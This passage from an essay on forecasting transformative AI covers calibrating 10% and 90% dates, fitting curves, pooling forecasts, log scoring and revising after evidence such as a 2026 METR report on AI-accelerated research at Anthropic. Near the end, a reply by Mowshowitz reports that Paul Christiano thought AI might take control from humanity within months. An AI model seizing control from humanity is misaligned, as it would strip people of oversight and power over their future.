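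Known errors of judgement can make the 10% date too early or too late, and correcting for them usually moves it only a little, so forecasters should change it only if a check turns up a specific mistake. The 90% date is more suspect. If forecasters gave it quickly, without thinking much about obstacles, it is probably too early, because overprecision, anchoring on an early date and mostly talking to like-minded people would all push it in that direction. If they have already worked through a list of obstacles and set aside some probability for unknown causes, they may have corrected for this, and moving the date again could make it too late.

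### Training and feedback

Training seems to help, at least with questions whose answers can be checked. When Alpert and Raiffa showed students their results and had them try again, the share of true values outside the students' 98% ranges dropped by nearly half, but was still around ten times as high as it should have been. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list training among five things that made the Good Judgment Project's forecasts accurate.

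Paying people for accuracy is less reliable. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study that offered people $2 for predicting their time on a task to within a minute, and $4 for predicting it to within 30 seconds. They predicted longer times than people who were offered no money, and their predictions were less accurate.

A forecaster can practise giving ranges for general-knowledge questions in an afternoon, and for AI questions that close within a year. This should show whether their ranges are habitually too narrow, but it tells them much less about a 90% date forty years away. The tournament's organisers chose questions about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely, and forecasters could learn from the answers within months or a few years, which nobody has yet been able to do for the arrival of transformative AI.

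## Drawing a full curve and combining forecasters

Three dates fix only three points on the cumulative curve. Ord's dates of about 2029, 2038 and 2126 don't give a probability that transformative AI arrives by 2050, so nobody can combine them with another person's probability for 2050 until the forecaster draws a curve through the dates to fill in the years between. A badly chosen curve can misrepresent what the forecaster said about the tails.

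### Joining the points

The simplest method is to draw straight lines between the points. Survey researchers usually fit a formula instead. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. Gamma distributions are right-skewed curves with two adjustable numbers, one that sets the shape and one that stretches the curve along the time axis. They include the curve produced by a constant hazard. With two adjustable numbers, the curve can pass through two points, but it will pass through a third only by chance.

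A curve fitted to only two of a forecaster's dates can badly misstate the third. Ord's 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 3, 12 and 100 years away. The gamma curve through the first two reaches 90% after only 32 years and 99.98% by year 100, which reduces Ord's one-in-ten chance of waiting more than a century to about one in 5,000.

Adamczewski found the same problem in the answers to the 2023 survey. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve passed through two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

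The cause was the rule for choosing the best curve. Earlier analyses minimised squared error, which takes the gap between the stated and fitted probability at each point, squares it and adds up the results. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead. If the forecaster stated p and the curve gives q, the log loss at that point is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Here are two possible curves for Ord's dates, scored both ways (lower is better):

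| | By year 3 | By year 12 | By year 100 | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's dates | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| Gamma through the first two points | 10% | 50% | 99.98% | 0.010 | 1.87 |
| Constant hazard, median 20 years | 10% | 34% | 97% | 0.030 | 1.45 |

The first curve has the lower squared error, since it fits two points perfectly, but it leaves almost no late tail. Raising a stated 90%, even to 100%, adds at most 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error, and so does lowering a stated 10% to zero. A miss at the 50% point can add as much as 0.25, so minimizing squared error favours a close fit in the middle over one at the ends. Log loss has no such limit, because log(1 − q) falls towards minus infinity as q approaches 100%. A curve therefore gets a large penalty for almost ruling out something to which the forecaster gave a 10% chance.

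Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither these nor log loss changed the pooled result much. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it. Averaging explains part of it, because if 15% of the fits raised a 90% probability to 100% in the same year, the average for that year would rise by only 1.5 percentage points.

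A single forecaster's curve should pass through every point they have stated, because there are no other forecasts to dilute the error if it misses one. Even then, the stated points don't determine the curve beyond them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* typically asks for 25%, 50% and 75% values and fits a formula to get the rest, and it warns that the results may be less reliable in the tails. Suppose one panellist gives 25%, 50% and 75% dates that are 5, 12 and 24 years away, and another gives 6, 12 and 24. A constant hazard fits the first set, and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale fits the second. The panellists' answers are almost the same, but the fitted 10% dates are 1.8 and 3.2 years away, and the fitted 90% dates are 40 and 45 years away. Anyone who wants a forecaster's 10% and 90% dates should ask for them directly.

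### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once every forecaster has a curve, we can average the curves in two obvious ways. We can average vertically on the chart, by picking a year and averaging the probabilities. Or we can average horizontally, by picking a probability, such as 90%, and averaging the years in which the curves reach it.

Suppose two forecasters expect a constant hazard, but one has a median of 4 years and the other 20. The last row of the table uses a third method, described below.

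| | 10% date (years away) | 50% date (years away) | 90% date (years away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.6 | 4 | 13.3 |
| Second forecaster | 3.0 | 20 | 66.4 |
| Average of probabilities | 1.0 | 8.1 | 46.5 |
| Average of years | 1.8 | 12 | 39.9 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3 | 8.1 | 24.0 |

Averaging probabilities keeps the forecasters' disagreement in both tails. The early tail comes mostly from the first forecaster, and the late tail almost entirely from the second. The first forecaster is practically certain that AI will arrive within 46.5 years, while the second gives a 20% chance that it won't. Averaging the two leaves a 10% chance that it won't, so the combined 90% date is 46.5 years away.

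Averaging the two forecasters' years gives exactly the curve of one person who expects a constant hazard with a median of 12 years, so part of their disagreement is lost. That curve has a 10% date of 1.8 years and a 90% date of 39.9 years. If we think the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, the chance of arrival is 17% within 1.8 years and 87% within 39.9 years.

Both methods give a mean wait of 17.3 years, but the standard deviation is 23.8 years when we average probabilities and 17.3 when we average years. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), a paper on forecasting epidemics, explains that averaging probabilities gives a variance equal to the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. Averaging years leaves out the second part, so it gives a smaller spread.

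The loss is easiest to see when forecasters are confident and far apart. If one is nearly sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2029 and 2031, and another is nearly sure it will arrive between 2059 and 2061, averaging their years gives a confident forecast of 2044 to 2046, which both consider almost impossible.

Howerton and colleagues argue that whether to average probabilities or years should depend on why the forecasts disagree. If each forecast describes a different way the world might be, the disagreement is real uncertainty and we should average probabilities. If the forecasts are noisy copies of one underlying forecast, the disagreement is closer to measurement error, and averaging years cancels some of it. Disagreement about AI dates looks mostly like the first kind, since people who expect AI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2045 differ about how AI research works.

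However, *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) raises a good objection to averaging probabilities, which is that the combined distribution is too wide when the individual forecasts are well calibrated. Averaging years can produce a range that is too narrow if each person's range is too narrow. The paper proposes averaging the curves along a slanted line, between the vertical (averaging probabilities) and the horizontal (averaging years).

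Tests on questions with known answers mostly favour averaging probabilities. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) used 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. The combined ranges failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 28 studies when Cooke averaged the experts' values at each probability (the equivalent of averaging years), but in only 2 when he averaged their probabilities. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed the test individually, so most had the kind of flaw that a wider combined range can help correct.

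*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites a contrary 2017 study in which averaging values did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. None of these tests covers a forecast forty years ahead. But people who give AI dates are probably overprecise too, which is a reason to prefer the wider result.

### Enormous answers and "never"

A more practical problem with averaging years in AI surveys is that a few enormous answers can swamp all the others. Averaging the 2023 survey answers that researchers gave as years would put the 50% date for HLMI about 1,310 years away, although the median answer was 20 years.

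Answers of "never" are an even bigger problem for averaging, because they have no number to average and leaving them out makes the result too early. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer, and the analysis excluded those answers. Even without them, the mean 50% date for a single broadly capable system able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for was 106 years away, while the median was 50 years away.

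When we average probabilities, "never" counts as 0% in every year. Suppose 85 of 100 forecasters expect a constant hazard with a median of 12 years and the other 15 say "never". The average curve levels off at 85%, so the group has no 90% date. This is the right answer if each of the 100 is equally likely to be correct. But if the 15 misread the question, their mistake has removed a 90% date that the other 85 agreed on. The same sensitivity to a minority of answers produced the date of 2843 for the full automation of labour.

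### What the median hides

Taking the median avoids both problems. In the example with 100 forecasters, the median curve is the one the 85 share, and its 90% date is 39.9 years away. The median curve is also the same whether we take the median of the probabilities in each year or of the years at each probability. Adamczewski thinks this is true because cumulative curves never fall, though he hasn't proved it, and Howerton and colleagues say it holds in most cases.

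The drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how far away the other forecasters are. If we add a third person, whose median date is 10 years away, to the original pair, the average of the three probabilities puts the 10%, 50% and 90% dates 1.2, 8.8 and 41 years away. The median curve is the new person's own, which puts them at 1.5, 10 and 33 years. It is below the average curve until about year 18 and above it afterward.

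For all six survey milestones Adamczewski plotted, including HLMI, surgeons and truck drivers, the median curve started below the mean curve and later overtook it. The median therefore put the early date later and the late date earlier, which makes the group look more certain.

The forecasts for full automation of labour show why a single curve of either kind describes a divided group badly. For 2040 and 2060, most researchers gave very low probabilities, but a minority gave high ones and pulled the mean above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers clustered near 0% and near 100%. By 2200 the median had passed the mean, because the sceptical minority behind the 2843 date pulled the mean down.

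Adamczewski used the median for his own headline dates, mainly because it gives the same answer in both directions. He has "very low" confidence that this improves on the mean. He is much more confident that analysts should show the range of opinion alongside any pooled curve. Neither the mean nor the median shows how widely researchers disagree. For 2048, his combined 20% date for tasks and occupations, the middle half of researchers gave chances from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the combined 80% date, they gave chances from 25% to 100%.

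### The geometric mean of odds

The third method converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root for n forecasters. People also call this averaging log odds. Its main attraction is that it responds to extreme probabilities. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
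| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The average barely changes when one forecaster becomes ten times more doubtful. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a pool based on log odds gives substantial weight to experts who assign something a very low probability. That is sensible if they have good evidence for it but dangerous if they are overconfident.

In the example with two forecasters, this method puts the 90% date only 24 years away, while averaging the probabilities puts it 46.5 years away. After 24 years, the first forecaster gives odds of 63 to 1 that AI has arrived and the second gives about 1.3 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 9 to 1, or 90%. The result depends heavily on the 63 to 1, but a forecaster who stated only 10%, 50% and 90% dates never gave those odds. The fitting formula supplied them, from the part of the curve most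 likely to be wrong.

Adamczewski couldn't apply the method to the survey directly, because many researchers gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined odds zero, and a 0% together with a 100% leaves them undefined. Replacing these answers with less extreme ones, such as 1% and 99%, avoids the problem, but the result depends heavily on which replacements are chosen.

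The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds a logical objection to using the geometric mean of odds. To apply it to dates, suppose three forecasters divide the future into "before 2030", "2030 to 2050" and "after 2050 or never", and each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each period 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. If we pool the cumulative probabilities instead, we get 32.5% by 2030 and 67.5% by 2050, which leaves 35% for the middle period. The result therefore depends on whether we pool the probabilities for each period or the cumulative ones. Averaging probabilities gives each period one third either way.

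The post also points out that every kind of average can be wrong when forecasters have independent evidence. If two people both start at 50% and each drops to 25% after a separate discovery, someone who knows about both discoveries should be at 10%. This rarely applies to AI dates, because most forecasters have seen the same models and read the same reports.

The geometric mean of odds has done well in practice. A commenter on the post reports that both it and the median far outperform the average of probabilities in the cases they care about, and that data from the forecasting site Metaculus show the same. This supports using it for yes-or-no questions that forecasters have studied closely. The evidence is weaker for a 90% date decades away, because nobody has had feedback on such forecasts and the extreme odds may come from a formula.

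Averaging forecasters' probabilities seems the best default for 10% and 90% dates. The median is a useful second figure when some answers look like mistakes. A large gap between the two is worth reporting because it shows that a minority of forecasters strongly disagrees.

### One forecaster with several models

A single forecaster faces the same choice when they have several models of AI progress. Suppose they give a 70% chance that current methods will be enough, in which case their model has a constant hazard with a median of 4 years. They give a 30% chance that AI needs new ideas, in which case the median is 20. Only one of these can be true, so they should average the probabilities, using 70% and 30% as weights:

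F(t) = 0.7 × F₁(t) + 0.3 × F₂(t)

The 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 0.8, 5.8 and 32 years away.

Averaging the models' medians with the same weights does not give the forecaster's median. The average is 8.8 years, but the forecaster's own probabilities imply a 63% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then. Averaging the 90% dates in the same way gives 29 years, which is too early. Using only the more likely model would be even further off, because its 90% date is 13 years away.

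The forecaster can quickly check the 90% date. By then, there is almost no chance under the fast model that transformative AI is still to come, so nearly all of the remaining 10% comes from the slow model. Since the slow model has a weight of 30%, the date should fall roughly when the chance under that model that transformative AI still hasn't arrived is one in three, which is about 32 years away.

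Some models differ only because their data are noisy. If one survey suggests that AI's contribution doubles every 4 months and another survey of the same engineers suggests every 6 months, the forecaster might reasonably use 5 months in a single model, with some allowance for error, because a larger survey would probably resolve the difference. Other models differ in their assumptions, such as whether AI needs new ideas, which no survey of engineers would resolve. The forecaster should therefore average the noisy measurements within each model first, then average the probabilities from models with different assumptions.

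## Scoring the dates and revising them

Anyone can compare a published curve with what happens next. The usual measure is the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A probability of 100% scores 0, and any lower probability scores below 0. The log score is log loss with the sign reversed, applied here to a real event instead of a fitted curve.

### What one outcome can show

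Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 4% chance, a rival gave it 30%, and it happens. Their log scores are −3.2 and −1.2. The difference of 2.0 is the logarithm of 7.5, because the rival gave the event 7.5 times as much probability. An onlooker should shift their trust towards the rival by this factor, called the likelihood ratio. If they had trusted the two equally, they should now favour the rival by 7.5 to 1. If they had favoured the first forecaster by 19 to 1, they should now favour the first by only about 2.5 to 1.

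If the event had not happened, the first forecaster would have gained by a ratio of only 96% to 70%, or about 1.4 to 1. It would take six or seven such non-events to make up for the loss from the one event that happened. Forecasters who give low chances to unlikely events therefore gain a little most of the time and occasionally lose a lot, and a single loss doesn't prove that their low chances were wrong.

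The log score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance is 10% can expect an average score of −0.33 if they say 10%, −0.41 if they say 2%, and −0.44 if they say 30%.

Scoring works badly for a 90% date decades away. The two forecasters from the earlier example both expect a 10% yearly chance of transformative AI for five years, after which one expects 7% a year and the other 3%. Their 90% dates are about 30 and 63 years away, but they get identical scores for the first five years, whatever happens. If transformative AI hasn't arrived after ten years, the forecaster with the later date will have given that outcome only 1.2 times the probability the other did, and after fifteen years only 1.5 times. If it arrives in year three, nobody will ever learn whose probabilities for the later years were better.

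Real forecasts have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI dates with the institute, reports when they expected a system that could pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI experts had a median of 2046 and a 90% interval from 2029 to 2100. If such a system appeared tomorrow, it would test only the first 5% of either forecast.

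The superforecasters and AI experts also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' advantage will be less than 1.1 times. The two groups also gave 75% and 87% for 2100, but few of the forecasters will be alive then to see those forecasts scored.

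### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the tournament's shorter questions already have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Both groups also gave low chances to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks:

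| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives the experts an advantage of about 65 to 1, which is too high because the outcomes share a cause. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four. If that one mistake explains all four misses, together they provide little more evidence than a single row of the table.

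The experts may have been more accurate about AI because they expected more from their own field, rather than because they understood it better. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on green technology, which made them less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median forecast improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the formula.

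More recent forecasts have also mostly been too slow. In October, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

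Todd's own forecasts for the LEAP panel were faster than most, but two of the five were far too slow. For example, Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons for the misses. First, Todd had guessed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to the older trend. Second, Todd had expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points, but early in a benchmark's life, going from 2% to 4% can be as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

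Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Amodei said AI would write all code for software engineers within a year. That August, Anthropic's engineers said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Applying Todd's ratio to Amodei's forecast gives a range of one to three years, which ends in March 2028.

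All these forecasts cover the same stretch of unusually fast progress, so they are not dozens of independent tests. If progress had returned to the older trend, the same forecasters might have looked too optimistic.

Not everyone was too slow, even in this period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Most had heard of it through the site's newsletter or social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

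| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

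As a group, the survey respondents were about right on benchmarks, with one clear underestimate. Their forecasts were much too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the true figure would have given too low a forecast, $19 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

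### The confident forecasts of the 1960s

Some older forecasts, by contrast, were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

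Neither man gave a probability. If Simon meant 90%, his 90% date was 1985. A doubter who gave the same event 30% would have put 70% on it not happening by then, against Simon's 10%, so the outcome would have favored the doubter by 7 to 1. If Simon meant 99%, the ratio would have been 70 to 1.

People could see Simon's 90% date fail because it was only twenty years away. A 90% date that is far too late will go unnoticed for a lifetime, so any list of failed 90% dates will consist mostly of dates that were too early. People also repeat these predictions because they failed so badly, but other predictions have been just as wrong by being too late. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites a 1903 New York Times estimate, made about two months before the Wright brothers flew, that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

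Simon and Minsky were too confident that AI would arrive by a late date, whereas the forecasters of 2022 gave too little chance to early successes. The same person can make both mistakes, by setting the 90% date too early and the 10% date too late. Moving the 10% date earlier after recent surprises is a way of learning from them, but also bringing the 90% date close may repeat Simon's mistake.

### From benchmarks to transformative AI

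An AI's olympiad medal should change a forecast of transformative AI only if the medal was more likely with transformative AI near than with it far off. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2032. They think a benchmark result has a 60% chance of occurring if transformative AI will arrive by then and a 40% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the result should raise their forecast from 30% to 39%. If they thought the result equally likely in both cases, it should leave their forecast unchanged, even if it surprised them.

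METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that asked experts and superforecasters in advance which results would change their estimates of the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. They said they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected this by 2027. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human expert's score on RE-Bench, so by their own account, these forecasters had little reason to revise their estimates.

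The same disagreement separates Lifland from Erdil. According to Epoch AI, they disagree more about what benchmark scores mean for real work than about how fast the scores will rise. The AI Digest survey couldn't settle this, because respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. Accurate forecasts of this year's benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of good judgement about the late tail.

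There is still some reason to think that benchmark errors carry over to ordinary work. In the April essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt added that the gap between METR's tests and ordinary company work, a factor of two or three in task length, didn't seem to be growing quickly. If the gap stays constant and time horizon doubles every four months, ordinary work is only four to six months behind the tests, so a surprise on the tests should soon show up there too. But the later OpenAI data that Naam cites suggest that the gap is widening, in which case the lag could grow to years.

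Results outside benchmarks are mixed. Revenue has beaten nearly every forecast, so customers must find AI useful. But as Todd and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had a large effect on economic growth or employment. Someone whose threshold is a research system should move their dates more in response to benchmark surprises than someone whose threshold is a transformed economy. In either case the 10% date should move more than the 90% date, because benchmarks don't measure the chance of a war or a long pause.

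### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the best recent example of dates being revised in response to evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) moved the team's dates later, largely because the team expected AI to give researchers less help. The following April, the team moved its dates earlier because METR had revised its measurements of time horizon and new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell from 5.5 to 4.5. In August the team moved its dates only slightly and felt somewhat more confident in them.

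Then, on 5 November, METR published its report on Anthropic, which measured what the December model had assumed would be small. Its researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, its models improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speedup was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

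From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Roughly, a speed of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which brings the total to about 1.7. The same 80% would give a speedup of 1.24 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end.

The chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November had been less than 4% even in the team's most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings. The estimate also put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, although in August the team had judged that events as a whole were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

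Kokotajlo moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from just before 2029 into 2027, and Lifland moved his from about 2030 into 2027. The team reached similar dates even without assuming that progress would keep accelerating. When they extended the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line, the milestone fell before the end of 2027. Their six methods gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but several relied on data from the same company.

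### How much the estimate should have changed

Scoring the 4% directly is slightly inaccurate, because nobody observed the speedup itself, only METR's estimate of it, which could be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speedup were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. A forecaster who gave such a speedup a 4% chance should then have given METR's report a chance of 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1, or about 13%. A rival who gave the speedup 30% should have given the report 31%. This reduces the rival's advantage from a ratio of 7.5 to about 2.4.

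The first forecaster should also raise their probability that the speedup is real from 4% to 25% (0.032 / 0.128). If they trusted METR more and assumed a false alarm rate of only 2%, the figure would be about 63%.

METR's unusual access is a reason to trust its estimate, but several sources of error could make the estimate too high or too low. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look fast. But the speedup may keep growing as AI takes over more research. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from checking the estimate properly.

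NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of its conclusions matched his, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Keeping only the runs of the team's full model that matched METR's estimate has a further weakness. When a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance, a thousand runs typically produce fewer than forty matches, and those runs have unusual settings. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That may be true, but the model may instead have the wrong structure. If so, the surviving runs match the speedup by accident, and the dates they give for later events deserve little trust. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error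 but reached no firm conclusion. This is a good reason to prefer their simpler extrapolations, which gave somewhat later dates.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes TheZvi, thought the team had moved in the right direction but slightly too far. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Others went further than the team, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who according to Mowshowitz thought AI might take control from humanity within six to twelve months.

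Mowshowitz also complained that people who made large changes after METR's report should have made them months earlier. AI companies had been saying publicly that their research was accelerating. He wrote that the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before the report, already included an estimated speedup of at least 1.5.

A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to raise their probability of arrival by 2030 should raise it now. The possible rises and falls in their forecast should then balance, weighted by probability and size. Forecasts on the site Metaculus seem to have broken this rule. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that the site's estimate for the first general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. A few moves in one direction can still be luck. If each move were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same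 way a quarter of the time.

Doubt about a source is a reason to revise a date part of the way at once, and the rest of the way when someone independent confirms the claim. People who waited for METR to confirm Anthropic's figures had reasonable doubts, since a company preparing to sell shares may want its technology to look fast, but by waiting they gave the figures no weight.

What happens by the end of 2027 will do little to settle who was right. If the team's chance is 60% and Mowshowitz's is 40%, either outcome will favor one forecast over the other by only 1.5 to 1. The team's forecast may also be impossible to score, because it assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Amodei has already called Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial", although Lifland expects it to shift the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only a few days. In 2028, two honest people could disagree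 about whether the forecast had failed or no longer counted.

### When nothing happens

Every year without transformative AI also calls for a revision, even if no other news arrives. The probability that a forecaster gave to that year is gone, and the rest has to grow to fill 100%. If the forecaster had given a share s to the time that has passed, the new date for any probability q is the year in which the old curve reaches

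s + q × (1 − s)

Ord's 10% date was about 2029. If that year ends without transformative AI, s is 0.1, so the new 10%, 50% and 90% dates are the years in which the old curve reached 19%, 55% and 91%. Ord gave about a one-in-five chance of arrival by 2031, so the 10% date would move to about 2031. The median would move only a little beyond 2038, so missing a 10% date changes the forecast as a whole only slightly.

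The changes are much larger when a forecaster expected the next few years to be the best chance. With a yearly chance of 10% for five years and 3% after that, the original 10%, 50% and 90% dates were about 1, 10.5 and 63 years from the start. Five years without arrival use up 41% of the probability. The new dates, counted from the same start, are:

- 10% date: year 8.5, when the old curve reached 47%
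- 50% date: year 28, when it reached 70%
- 90% date: year 81, when it reached 94%

The median and the 90% date both move by about 17 years, although only five have passed, because it takes 17 years at 3% a year to reach the same total chance of arrival as five years at 10%. The chance of arrival by the old median date is now only 15%. All these changes follow from the original forecast, and the forecaster could have published them in advance, though an observer might see them as moving the goalposts.

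Other patterns of hazard lead to different revisions. The table compares three of the earlier examples, with all dates given as years still to wait:

| Yearly chance | Wait at the start (10%, 50%, 90%) | Wait after five years without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 3% after year five | 1, 10.5, 63 | 3.5, 23, 76 |
| 5.6% throughout | 1.8, 12, 40 | 1.8, 12, 40 |
| 3%, then 10% after year five | 3.5, 10, 25 | 1, 6.6, 22 |

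Each year that transformative AI doesn't arrive, the calendar dates always move later, but the remaining wait can get longer, get shorter or stay the same. It stays the same under a constant hazard, meaning that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard can consistently say every year that AI is twelve years away, though this may sound evasive.

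The third case resembles a puzzle in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). When people search for something without finding it, the chance that the next search will succeed can rise while the chance of ever succeeding falls. If a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight equally likely drawers, each drawer has a 10% chance of containing it. Finding the first four drawers empty eliminates 40 of the original 100 percentage points, leaving 60. The chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 10/60, or 17%, while the chance that it is in the desk at all falls from 80% to 40/60, or 67%.

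Years can take the place of drawers. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of the next eight years and 20% to everything later, including "never", should revise like this:

| Years passed without AI | Chance of arrival in the next year | Chance of arrival by the end of year eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 6 | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Such a forecaster can become more worried about next year and more doubtful about the whole period without contradiction. People find this hard to see. The post *hope function*, which introduces the transcript of the study, stresses how much trouble the participants had reaching the correct answer. A forecaster who revises by instinct may make the same mistake, either by losing hope of an arrival too soon or by forgetting that each year without one counts against the whole period. Calculating the new dates from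 the old curve is safer.

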